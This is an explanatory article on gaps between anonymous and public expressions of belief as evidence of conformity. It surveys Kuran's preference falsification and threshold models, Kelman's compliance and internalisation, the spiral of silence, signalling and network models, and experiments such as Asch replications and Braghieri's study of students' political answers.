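# Gaps between anonymous and public expressions of belief as evidence of conformity

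## What a gap between private and public belief is

The public-private gap is the difference between how a group's members answer a question anonymously and how they answer it under their own names. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have studied such gaps for decades, mainly because a gap can be a sign of conformity, in which people say what those around them want to hear. These gaps matter to anyone deciding how far to trust an apparent consensus, including anyone who wonders what artificial intelligence researchers really think about the dangers of their field.

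Suppose an engineer is in a project meeting when the head of her department asks whether the product will be ready by June. Everyone, including her, says yes. That afternoon, she answers the same question on an unsigned form and ticks "no". Her "yes" was a public statement, a view expressed under her own name to an audience that could reward or punish her for it. Her "no" was an anonymous answer. Her private belief is what she actually thinks about the June date, whether or not she ever says it.

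The tick is only another report, not the belief itself. She may have misread the form, ticked "no" out of irritation with her boss, or hoped that a pessimistic tally would get the team more time. She may have no settled view about June. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, have to assume that each respondent holds one true answer, which the spoken answer either matches or doesn't. They concede that the assumption fails for people who have no particular attitude on a subject but answer anyway.

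Some theorists doubt that there is a hidden belief behind what people say. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs and preferences as things people attribute to one another, and to themselves, to make sense of patterns of conduct. On that view, a "private" preference is an idealisation, and a person has only a set of opinions that they voice in some company and not in other company. Even someone who rejects this philosophy can accept that an anonymous questionnaire is one more social setting, with fewer observers. Its answers deserve more trust than what people say in a meeting where candour is punished, but they may deserve less if nothing said in the meeting is punished, since people who put their names to their views have some reason to think first.

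### Falsifying, keeping quiet and misjudging others

The engineer in the meeting engaged in preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating one's wants or beliefs because of perceived social pressure. Kuran's own definition is in terms of preferences. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him as defining a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures", and falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from it. If the engineer had said nothing, that would have been self-censorship, which means staying silent about a view without asserting the opposite. Pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, concerns what people know about each other. It is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately believe.

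Falsification, self-censorship and misjudging what others believe often occur together, and writers confuse them, but any of them can occur alone. Suppose the ten people on the engineer's team have all told one another over lunch that June is hopeless, and then all ten tell the boss that June is fine. They have all falsified their beliefs, but none of them is wrong about what the others think. Or suppose one member of the team votes for a party the rest dislike. She censors herself by saying nothing when politics comes up, but she never pretends to agree and knows exactly how outnumbered she is.

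Ross and Wang use the standard example of student drinking to illustrate pluralistic ignorance without falsification. Many students overestimate how much most other students enjoy heavy drinking. Some drink along and regret it afterwards. Hardly anyone asks them to declare that heavy drinking is good, so they have no public position to falsify.

Researchers have been careless with this distinction, which has practical consequences. Ross and Wang object to an influential review by the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck, who described pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it. That description fits falsification better. If students have misread one another, accurate figures about drinking should help, though Ross and Wang expect them to work slowly. Accurate figures would not help the ten engineers, who already have them and are afraid of the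 boss. Falsification also tends to end more suddenly, in the collapses that Kuran's threshold model describes.

Real data usually show both falsification and self-censorship. Econlib reports on confidential interviews that researchers at Northwestern University held with 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. More than 80 per cent said they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views to suit a professor, which is falsification. Some 77 per cent disagreed with the idea that gender identity should override biological sex in areas such as sport and healthcare, and said they would never voice the disagreement, which is self-censorship. Asked whether they had *ever* pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to get on, 88 per cent said yes, but a single essay in a whole degree is enough to count. The interviews were also confidential rather than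 anonymous, so the interviewer knew who was talking. One of Econlib's readers objected that students who shade their essays to please a professor may also shade their interviews to please a researcher.

### Compliance and internalised conformity

When social pressure changes what people say but not what they believe, their conformity is called compliance. Pressure, example and argument from others can also change the belief itself, which is called internalised conformity. This leaves no gap between public and private belief, because people now say what they think.

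The social psychologist Herbert Kelman came to this distinction through an experiment on schoolchildren, which he recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Seventh-graders heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman put strong pressure on some of them to agree with the speaker, using firm instructions and an assured reward, and left others much freer. The pressured group agreed with the speaker most in their essays, but questionnaires before and after the talk showed that the freer group's opinions had moved most toward the speaker's.

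Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested a finer division into three processes. In compliance, someone accepts influence to win approval or a reward, or to avoid disapproval or punishment, and the new behaviour appears only when the influencer can observe it. In identification, someone takes on a view as part of a relationship or role that matters to her. She expresses the view even when unobserved, but only while the relationship is on her mind. In internalisation, someone accepts a view because it fits her own values, usually from a source she finds expert and trustworthy, and the view no longer depends on the source.

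In Kelman's experiment, Black college freshmen heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Kelman presented the speaker to different groups as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but no surveillance, and one with neither. The powerful speaker influenced answers only under surveillance. The attractive speaker influenced them only when students had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker influenced them in all three conditions.

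An anonymous form removes only surveillance. It should therefore remove compliance, but it will leave internalised views unchanged and may leave identification in place too. A questionnaire that opens with "As a member of this profession..." reminds respondents of their relationship to the group, even if nobody will ever see who filled it in.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people yield to a group. Normative influence is influence to conform to what others expect, and informational influence is influence to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence can make people say things they don't believe, while informational influence normally changes what they believe. Yielding to informational influence can be reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard compare it to trusting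 a measuring instrument over one's own eyes when two lines only look unequal. The two kinds of influence usually occur together, so they are hard to separate outside a laboratory. Even in the anonymous version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who could see the group's wrong answers made more errors than people in an earlier study who had judged alone.

A gap can therefore reveal compliance, but the absence of a gap does not show that people judged independently. Suppose there are two departments of a hundred engineers each. In one, all hundred study the schedule separately and eighty conclude that June is realistic. In the other, three senior people study it, the rest take their word, and eighty again believe that June is realistic. Signed and unsigned polls would both give 80 per cent in each department, so there would be no gap in either, even though the first result is based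 on a hundred assessments and the second on three.

A gap that shrinks over the years may mean that the pressure to conform has eased and people now say what they always thought. It may also mean that people have come to believe what they were pressured to say. As Ross and Wang point out, Kuran allows that people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes come to hold it, and so escape the discomfort of insincerity.

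### When a respondent misreports

Survey researchers face a narrower version of the problem. When they ask a direct question, meaning an ordinary one whose answer reveals the respondent's stated view, they want to know whether the answer is truthful. The traditional term for untruthful answers of this kind is "social desirability bias". Blair and colleagues find that term imprecise because it doesn't specify who desires the answer and ignores people who worry about a fine or a beating more than embarrassment. They use "sensitivity bias" to mean the error that arises because respondents fear how others will judge or punish a true answer. In their social reference theory, an answer has this bias if and only if four conditions hold at once.

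1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, that is, a person or group whose reaction she considers when she answers.
2. She thinks the referent can work out her answer, exactly or approximately.
3. She thinks she knows which answer (or which refusal to answer) the referent prefers.
4. She expects that failing to give that answer will bring a cost on herself, on other people or on a group.

The engineer in the meeting meets all four conditions. Her boss is the referent, hears her answer, wants a yes, and writes her appraisal. If any one condition is missing, she has no reason to misreport. If she answers without thinking of the boss or anyone else, she isn't trying to please anybody. If the form is unsigned and she believes the promise of anonymity, she doesn't expect the boss to learn what she ticked. If the boss started on Monday and nobody knows what he thinks about June, she may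 be nervous, but she doesn't know which answer would please him. And if she handed in her notice last week, his displeasure can't hurt her. Blair and colleagues cite a study of vote buying in the Philippines that found little misreporting. Its author speculated that this was partly because the authorities rarely enforce the law against vote buying, so respondents may have had little to fear from admitting it.

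All four conditions depend on what the respondent thinks, so a survey firm's precautions matter only as far as she believes in them. In the 2014–2015 round of the Afrobarometer, a face-to-face survey in African countries, interviewers ended by asking who the respondent thought had sent them. Blair, Coppock and Moor show in their supplementary materials that the answers varied widely between people and between countries. Some respondents named the government, others a party, a university or a foreign organisation, and the list of answers also has a category for God. Neighbours can therefore believe they are answering to different sponsors, even when the questionnaire names the same one.

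The referent can also be oneself. A man who cannot admit to himself that he failed to vote will misreport on any form, even an anonymous one, because he will always know what he answered. Referents can also want different things. The engineer's boss may want optimism while her fellow engineers admire bluntness, so it is hard to predict which way her public statement will lean. Some people exaggerate their dissent in front of others.

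Let π* be the share of a group that truly holds a view and π the share that admits to it when asked directly. The bias is δ = π − π*. When people hide a view and nobody falsely claims it, the size of δ is π* multiplied by the share of holders who deny it. If 40 per cent of a department doubt the June date and half the doubters deny it, the direct question gives a figure 20 points too low. If only 4 per cent doubt it and all of them deny it, the error is 4 points. Measured biases are typically below ten points, and a bias that small can occur even when every member of a small minority hides their view.

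The "if and only if" in the theory is a way to organise expectations, and no experiment has established it as a law. It is useful because anyone who suspects conformity has to name the referent, the answer the referent prefers, and the consequence the respondent fears for giving a different answer. Blair and colleagues suggest asking respondents about these three things. The theory doesn't cover internalised conformity, because someone who has adopted the boss's optimism gives her true answer when she says yes.

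### Innocent sources of a gap

Survey answers can be wrong even when respondents aren't afraid to tell the truth. Blair and colleagues mention technical errors, misunderstandings between interviewer and respondent, memory failures, and survey staff who make up answers. Anonymous survey answers and public statements can also differ for other reasons, because the two are usually collected separately.

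- The people who fill in the form may not be the people who speak in public, so the totals can differ even if every individual says the same thing in both places.
- The wording may differ: "Is June realistic?" and "Do you support the June plan?" can draw different honest answers from the same engineer.
- The dates may differ, and a supplier may have gone bankrupt in between.
- A spokeswoman has a duty to state her employer's position, and a contract may forbid an employee to discuss the matter at all, which limits what they say without showing that they fear their colleagues' opinion.
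- Some people tick boxes carelessly, or for fun, when no name goes with the answer.

Voter turnout shows how hard it is to separate such causes even when official records exist. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74 per cent of respondents said they had voted, while the official turnout was 63 per cent. Some of the eleven-point gap could have come from non-voters who were ashamed to admit it, some from voters being more willing to take part in the survey, and some from people remembering a different election. For a long time, researchers had trouble matching respondents to their individual voting records, so they could not tell which explanation was right. The most recent studies, which overcame this problem, concluded that misreporting was a major part of the gap, though matching records cannot show whether a respondent lied or misremembered.

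## Theories of why people misstate their beliefs and how silence breaks

The engineer who falsely tells her boss that June is fine must choose between annoying him and feeling like a coward. Most theories of conformity start from a trade-off like this one. They differ in what they assume people fear and how much they assume listeners can infer, so they make different predictions about when a public-private gap should appear and in which direction.

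### Kuran's threshold model

Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* divides the payoff from a public statement into three parts. Intrinsic utility is what the speaker gets from the group's eventual decision. Reputational utility is what she gains or loses from how other people respond to her statement. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, and she loses some of it whenever she misstates her beliefs. She chooses the statement with the highest total.

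Intrinsic utility can matter a great deal on a committee of five, where one vote may change the result, but it hardly matters in a large group. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves it out of his model of revolutions because one citizen has almost no influence on who governs. If no single person's participation makes a difference, it is hard to see why anyone takes the risk of joining a revolution. Economists call this the paradox of revolution, which Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, trace to Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock. Kuran's answer is that people choose sides for personal reasons, including integrity.

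In the 1989 model a government stands at position 0 and an opposition at position 1. Each citizen has a private preference x somewhere between them, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and she declares a public preference y. Her payoff is

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputational utility, which grows with the share of people who publicly support the side a person picks, since supporters of a movement give each other company and protection. N is the utility of integrity, which shrinks as her public statement moves away from her private preference. Kuran also assumes that people who stay neutral fare so badly that everyone publicly picks a side.

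Let S be the share of people she expects to declare for the opposition. For simplicity, assume that both kinds of utility rise linearly and count equally (Kuran's own curves are more general). Declaring for the opposition is then worth S + x, and declaring for the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). She prefers the opposition once S is greater than 1 − x, which is her threshold. The threshold is 10 per cent for someone with x = 0.9 and 40 per cent for someone with x = 0.6.

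In Kuran's model, people have different thresholds for changing sides because pretending compromises some people's integrity more than others'. In Tullock's earlier theory, people care only about rewards and punishments, so they all have reason to change sides at the same moment. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978, and that some stayed loyal at great personal risk even after he had fallen. In his model, these are the people who liked the Shah most, because pretending to oppose him would have compromised their integrity most.

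### Similar groups that look opposite in public

The idea that thresholds can make crowds of very similar people behave very differently is older than Kuran's article. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces it to the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling.

All ten engineers on a team privately doubt that they can meet a June deadline. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak up before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 speaks up whatever the others do. The engineer with threshold 1 then speaks up, followed by the engineer with threshold 2, and so on. By the end of the meeting, all ten have voiced their doubts.

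In the team next door, one engineer is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, so the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 speaks, but the other nine stay silent and appear optimistic, because each of them needs at least two others to speak first. An anonymous poll would find ten doubters in each team, so the public-private gap is zero in the first team and 90 percentage points in the second. A manager who sat in on both meetings would probably conclude that the teams had very different opinions of the schedule.

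Kuran gets the same result with a whole population. In one of his examples, public opposition is stable only at zero or 100 per cent. If people expect it to be below 20 per cent, it disappears, and if they expect it to be above that, it grows until it is unanimous. A modest rise in the rewards for joining the opposition can eliminate the outcome with no opposition, so that everyone publicly opposes the government even though nobody's private preference has changed. In another example, a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme anti-government position, yet there is no public opposition.

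The gap can also change direction. In the straight-line version, a citizen with x = 0.3, who privately prefers the government, joins the opposition once she expects more than 70 per cent of people to do so. Unanimous opposition therefore includes people who are now hiding their preference for the government. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often persecute their own followers. Their leaders have just watched a regime's support collapse, and have good reason to suspect that some of their own support is also insincere.

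Kuran's model predicts no gap among people whose private views are already the rewarded ones, or among people who care much more about integrity than reputation. A gap can also close because private beliefs change, including those of people who never misstated them. According to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's ideas, someone who has never heard anyone argue that caste systems are unfair may never think of the argument herself.

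### What sets off a cascade, and whether anyone could have known

In Kuran's model, growing discontent alone does not break a silence, because the discontented are each waiting for others to speak first. Something has to change what people expect others to say or the penalty they expect for speaking.

Kuran thinks the Shah helped make open opposition less risky when, trying to get ahead of American pressure over human rights, he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians who came before military courts. In Petrograd in February 1917, rumours of a food shortage, a lockout at a large factory, off-duty soldiers with nothing to do and a march for Women's Day put a large crowd on the streets, where people could see how many others were angry. Ayatollah Khomeini produced the same effect deliberately by organising strikes and demonstrations. Kuran also mentions a less dramatic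 trigger, in which someone exposes how many people have been misstating their beliefs. A published anonymous poll could do that.

An obvious objection is that this kind of explanation can be fitted to any outcome afterwards. Nobody measured thresholds in Tehran in 1977, so if the Shah had survived, a theorist could have explained that just as well by assuming slightly higher thresholds. The evidence of hidden hatred also comes partly from what people said after the regime fell, and Kuran warns that those who served a fallen government have every reason to claim they did so only out of fear.

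Kuran replies that surprises of this kind are in principle hard to foresee, because people are hiding the information a forecaster would need. He has good evidence that the surprise was real. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Historians later found plenty of warning signs, which Kuran attributes to hindsight. After a revolution, it is easy to notice the strikes that preceded it and forget the similar countries where similar strikes did not lead to one.

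This is a fair defence of the model's failure to give dates, but it is not evidence for the model, since a theory that predicts surprise is consistent with any surprise. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations built to test Kuran's account of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. Such simulations can show which conditions make a cascade more likely, but they cannot show what thresholds real people had, so they don't settle whether the model is right either.

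Other parts of the theory are easier to test. Anonymous answers collected *before* a collapse should show more opposition than public statements. Among people who face the same risks, those with the strongest private views should speak first. Kuran defines "revolutionary potential" as roughly the size of the jump that could happen minus the size of the push needed to start it. In the example with a tipping point at 20 per cent, it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. He hoped that pollsters might one day track it, but he recognised that announcing a high potential could start the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it.

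### The spiral of silence

The pollsters Kuran had in mind worked at the Allensbach Institute in Germany, whose founder, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, had proposed her own theory of public opinion in the 1970s. She argued that people fear isolation and constantly watch which opinions are gaining ground. In her account, people talk freely when they think their side is winning and go quiet when they think it is losing. Their silence makes the losing side look smaller than it is, which silences more of its supporters in a continuing spiral. To measure willingness to speak, her interviewers asked people whether they would join in if a stranger on a long train journey raised a controversial subject.

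In this theory, a gap can arise without anyone lying. If a town splits evenly on a question, and 80 per cent of one camp but only 40 per cent of the other will talk about it, a visitor will hear from twice as many people in the first camp. The gap comes entirely from self-censorship, so comparing what each speaker says in public and anonymously would not reveal it. One would have to ask the people who said nothing. The theory predicts little or no gap among people who believe, rightly or wrongly, that most others agree with them, and among people committed enough not to mind being alone.

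*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies and found that people are more willing to express political opinions they think others share, but the average correlation is only about 0.10. In a group where half feel they are in the majority, half feel outnumbered, and half of all members speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55 per cent of those who feel they are in the majority speak, against 45 per cent of those who feel outnumbered. An even split of opinion would then sound like 55 to 45, which is a much smaller effect than the near-total silence in Kuran's examples.

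An average over many political issues may hide larger effects where people have more to lose. An employee who contradicts her boss, for example, risks more than the awkward hour that most citizens risk when they discuss politics with a stranger on a train.

A correlation also cannot show which came first, because people who talk a lot about their opinions may attract agreement and come to think that everyone shares them. A spiral is also a process over time, which a single survey cannot capture. In *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, Matthes complained that few studies had tested this process. He surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and found support for the dynamic version of the theory when he compared changes in how they saw the climate of opinion with changes in their willingness to speak.

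### When a statement reveals what kind of person you are

In Kuran's model, people are rewarded or punished for what they say. In signalling models, listeners care what kind of person the speaker is and treat what she says as evidence of this.

*A Theory of Conformity* (1994), by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, presents a model in which people have different private leanings and think best of those whose leanings are near the middle. People in the model cannot see each other's leanings, so they infer them from behaviour. Each person wants to act on her true leaning but also wants others to think she is a moderate.

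If people care only a little about esteem, each of them shifts her behaviour toward the middle, but people with different leanings still behave differently. Listeners who understand this incentive can therefore infer each person's true leaning, so they lose no information despite the gap between public and private expression.

If people care a lot about esteem, many of them give the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how realistic June is, everyone with a private view between 3 and 7 might say exactly 5. Saying 4 would be a small change, but the speaker would lose a lot of esteem, because listeners would assume that anyone willing to depart from the common answer must be a real pessimist. The harsh punishment for small deviations follows from what listeners infer, so Bernheim does not have to assume it. People with extreme views still answer differently, because giving the common answer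 would require too large a pretence.

Bunching also makes honest statements less informative. An engineer whose true view is 5 says 5, so she has no gap between her private and public views. But her listeners cannot distinguish her from a colleague who says 5 and believes 3, and she has no way to show them that she is sincere.

Stephen Morris, another economist, analysed in *Political Correctness* (2001) why an adviser might lie to a decision-maker even when both want the same thing. His example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action doesn't work. She isn't racist, but racists also oppose affirmative action, and if she reports her conclusion, the policymaker may take her for one of them and ignore her advice in future. So she recommends the policy. Her motive can be entirely public-spirited, since she may care about her reputation only because she wants her future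 advice to be useful.

A numerical example shows what listeners lose when speakers suppress their evidence. A company asks a consultant whether to outsource its software. Before she speaks, the chance that outsourcing is the right decision is 50 per cent. A quarter of consultants take commissions from suppliers and always recommend outsourcing. The rest are honest and have evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, but some of them suppress it when it favours outsourcing, to avoid looking as if a supplier has paid them. Bayes' rule gives the results below.

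| Honest consultants suppress evidence for outsourcing | Chance outsourcing is right after "outsource" | Chance outsourcing is right after "don't" | Chance that a consultant who says "outsource" is on commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 20% | 40% |
| Half the time | 63% | 40% | 57% |
| Always | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both answers, even the respectable "don't", become less informative. If honest consultants never suppress a recommendation to outsource, "don't" leaves only a 20 per cent chance that outsourcing is right, and the company can act on that, but if they always suppress it, "don't" leaves the company's estimate unchanged. As the last column shows, when more honest consultants avoid the word "outsource", those who still use it look more corrupt, which gives the remaining honest ones a stronger reason to avoid it. In Morris's full game, the biased advisers are strategic too,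 and may imitate the honest ones to win trust. If advisers care enough about reputation, no statement conveys any information.

Morris's model predicts that, compared with anonymous answers, public statements will lean away from whatever the distrusted people are known to favour. If the boss suspects engineers of padding schedules out of laziness, an honest engineer will hide her doubts about the June date. If her colleagues suspect one another of flattering the boss, she may exaggerate those doubts. The model predicts no gap when nobody suspects the adviser of bias, or when she cares far more about the current decision than about her future influence.

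### Scientists who want both truth and agreement

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) simulates communities in which scientists share data as well as opinions, but the data often fail to correct the distortions caused by conformity.

Their scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B works slightly more often, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment she prefers on a few patients, sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without conformity, she uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Weatherall and O'Connor add a term, so that using treatment A is worth

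k(a − b) + (her estimate of A's success rate)

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B in the last round, and k measures how much she wants to match them. The formula for B is the mirror image.

These simulations used ten scientists in randomly drawn networks and a B that works 55 per cent of the time. At k = 0, 96 per cent of the communities came to agree correctly that B is better. At k = 0.1, only 55 per cent settled on using B. At k = 1, all the scientists did the same thing in 99 per cent of simulations but shared the same belief in only about 16 per cent, so most communities acted unanimously while their members privately disagreed.

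Under strong conformity, with k at 0.5, communities found the best treatment about as often as they would have by choosing at random, 34 per cent of the time with three treatments and 19 per cent with five. Without conformity, they found the best of five more than 88 per cent of the time. Conformity does less damage when the better treatment is much better, partly because the scientists then lose more by conforming.

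Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, is a historical example. He had supervised a smallpox variolation in Turkey, a procedure that protects the patient with a small dose of infected matter. He knew it worked but hesitated to perform it in front of his British colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor are careful about such cases because other doctors may simply have doubted the new practice, and an outside observer can't distinguish disbelief from conformity.

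The shape of the network also matters. At k = 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, settled on the better treatment 87 per cent of the time. Adding one scientist at the centre with links to everyone cut this to 57 per cent, because the most influential scientist was then also under the most pressure to conform. (The text of Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), a version that replaces two faulty charts, gives the same figures.) When two tight cliques had only one link between them, they could settle permanently on different treatments. The scientist who links them may see enough evidence from the other clique to know that her own clique is wrong, and still conform to it.

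*Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2019) models people who share opinions but not data. Each person gives a weight α to saying what she thinks is true and 1 − α to agreeing with her neighbours. A person with α = 0.6 cares more about truth than agreement. If her neighbours are evenly divided, she endorses a claim when she thinks it more likely true than false. If they all endorse it, she does too, provided she thinks it has more than about a 17 per cent chance of being true. If they all reject it, she endorses it only when she is more than about 83 per cent sure it is true.

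Listeners in this model know that people conform, but not how much any particular person does, so they discount what people say. They learn little from a statement that agrees with all of the speaker's neighbours. They learn most from lone dissent, but it is rare, and on average the most informative statements come from people whose neighbours are evenly split. In Mohseni and Williams's simulations of groups of up to twenty people, the ring did best and the star, in which everyone's only neighbour is the person at the centre, did worst. A single dissenter in a ring gives two other people a divided neighbourhood, which leaves them freer to say what they think. Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, use simpler agents who average the opinions they hear, and find that the more a person conforms, the less she influences the group's final beliefs.

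Conformity sometimes helps groups in models like these. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which each person receives one private clue and can share only an opinion. Following the majority then pools many independent clues, which often makes the group more accurate. They think this advantage mostly disappears once people can share their data directly.

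The two network models predict different long-run outcomes. Mohseni and Williams prove that their groups eventually come to believe the truth and to say so, which closes the gap, while Weatherall and O'Connor's communities can stay wrong indefinitely. The outcomes differ mainly because Mohseni and Williams's people keep receiving private evidence about the truth whatever they say in public. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists learn about a treatment only if someone in their part of the network uses it, so once conformity has led a community to settle on treatment A, it stops producing evidence about B. An anonymous survey would reveal any members who still privately prefer B. But in some of these communities everyone sincerely believes that A is better, because nobody has tried B for years, and the survey would show no gap.

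## Experiments that change who can see the answer

The most direct way to test whether an audience changes what people say is to choose at random who gets one. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of a department's 200 engineers. Those who get heads answer a question about the June deadline on a form that has their name on it and goes to the boss, while those who get tails answer the same question on an unsigned form that goes into a sealed box. If 80 per cent of the named forms and 55 per cent of the unsigned ones are optimistic, chance might explain some of the 25-point difference but hardly all of it. The rest must come from naming the engineers and sending their answers to the boss.

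Assigning people to the anonymous or public group by coin flip rules out most explanations for a gap other than conformity. Pessimists are equally likely to land in either group, so the two groups hold the same private beliefs on average. Everyone also reads the same question in the same week, and nobody is speaking for an employer. A researcher who compares an anonymous survey with newspaper interviews can't count on any of these conditions.

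Fear may not explain the whole difference between signed and anonymous answers, because an engineer who has to sign her form may also think harder about the question. Nobody fills in both forms, so the researcher can't tell which engineers misstated their beliefs. The experiment also measures only the average difference between the two groups. If ten engineers exaggerate their optimism to please the boss and another ten exaggerate their doubts by the same amount to impress their colleagues, the experiment will show no gap.

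### Wrong answers about lines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked small groups to say aloud which of several lines was the same length as a given line. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The rest worked for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. According to Lumen Learning's psychology textbook page *Group Behavior*, 76 per cent of the real participants went along with the group at least once.

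Counting everyone who gave in at least once makes people look more pliable than they were, because someone who gave in once counts the same as someone who gave in every time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with a sample of 210, putting each real participant in a group with five accomplices. The error rate was 33 per cent, which matches Asch's results and means that people gave the right answer about two times in three, even against a unanimous group.

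Asch's participants answered in front of the people who were contradicting them, so their errors alone cannot show whether they had stopped trusting their eyes or just didn't want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard compared a face-to-face version with an anonymous one, in which participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. People made fewer errors in the anonymous version, and the difference is a rough measure of compliance. If participants believed they were anonymous, the remaining errors cannot have come from fear of being identified.

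People who answer anonymously may still go along with a group because they care about its success. When Deutsch and Gerard told some of the anonymous participants that the most accurate groups would win a prize, those participants yielded far more often, even though nobody could see who had pressed which button.

Bond, in *Group Size and Conformity* (2005), reviewed 125 Asch-type studies and argued that normative influence should be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately and learn the majority's view indirectly. To make the studies comparable, Bond included only those in which a single person judged lines while facing a unanimous majority. But any random assignment took place within individual studies, so those that used private answers may have differed from the others in ways that also affected conformity.

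The rate of conformity is not fixed across settings. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries with more collectivist cultures. Yet Franzen and Mader, working in Switzerland, found the same rate of conformity as Asch had seven decades earlier.

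When Franzen and Mader paid participants for correct answers, the error rate fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The drop is evidence of compliance, since a payment can make people more willing to report what they see but cannot improve their eyesight much. About three quarters of the errors remained, although a larger payment might have eliminated more.

Franzen and Mader also presented participants with political statements, and found a conformity rate of 38 per cent. This doesn't measure quite the same thing as the rate for line judgments, because a political opinion has no correct answer from which to count errors, but the pressure clearly works on opinions too. It is less clear whether people yield more when the question is more ambiguous. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites a replication by Lalancette and Standing that used a more ambiguous task than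 unequal lines and got mixed results.

### What students will say about politics

*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) applied the method to opinions that students have more reason to hide. Braghieri surveyed 1,699 undergraduates at UC Santa Barbara and UC San Diego in three waves between 2019 and 2023. Students rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery, the removal of Confederate statues and the deportation of illegal immigrants. They also rated bland statements, including one about abolishing the penny, so that Braghieri could check whether an audience affected only the answers on sensitive subjects.

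Students in the private condition read that their answers were completely anonymous. Students in the public condition read that about 200 others at their university would see their individual answers, and that they didn't need to enter their names because the university's system already had them. In the last wave, the next screen displayed the student's own first and last name. The instructions, which Braghieri reproduces, implied that the audience would see names without stating it outright. A student who noticed this may have felt safe, in which case the experiment understates the effect of a truly public answer.

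Public answers were closer to the views that students considered acceptable on campus, by about 0.13 standard deviations on an index of the sensitive statements. That shift would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and equals about a fifth of a point per statement on the scale from 0 to 10. The largest shift, a third of a point, was on whether racial microaggressions are an important problem at the university. Most of the shifts on individual statements were too small to rule out chance, but answers to all eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave shifted in the same direction, and answers to the bland statements, as a group, hardly changed.

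An earlier draft, Braghieri (2021), covered only the first wave of 320 students and reported a shift of 0.24 standard deviations. The margin of error for a sample that small is roughly 0.22 either way, so the later figure doesn't contradict it. But the draft's estimate was nearly twice as large, which is a good reason to be cautious about large gaps in small samples.

Independent and Republican students adjusted their answers more than Democratic students did. In the first wave, the gap between the opinions of self-described liberals and those of everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so public statements made the campus look more united than it was.

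Braghieri tested whether the two camps differed only because many Democrats were already at the acceptable end of the scale and had no room to move. If so, the difference should have been greatest on the statements where most Democrats had given the most acceptable answer possible. Across ten statements, the difference was, if anything, smaller on those statements.

### Flattering answers without an audience

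All of these experiments treat the anonymous answer as the honest one. Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, tested how much people flatter themselves even when no one is watching. They asked students at the University of Arkansas about eight actions, including giving a dollar to a children's hospital, giving a dollar to Donald Trump's campaign and stealing a dollar from another participant. One group of 91 students made the choices with real money, while another 96 only said what they would do. Another 39 rated how socially desirable each action was.

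The more admired an action was, the more people overstated their willingness to take it. Overstatement rose by 3.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in an action's rating. The students rated the donation to the children's hospital most virtuous, and 75 per cent of the second group claimed they would make it, but only 62 per cent of the first group did.

Brownback and colleagues promised both groups that only the researchers would see an individual's responses. Their experiment therefore compares claims that had no consequences with choices that did, and does not measure a gap between public and private answers. Some students may have sincerely overestimated their generosity. But it is hard to see why sincere mistakes would so consistently favor the virtuous answer unless people also like to think well of themselves.

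An anonymous survey can therefore be biased in the same direction as public statements, but less strongly. When it is, the gap between the two will be smaller than the difference between what people say in public and what they believe or would do.

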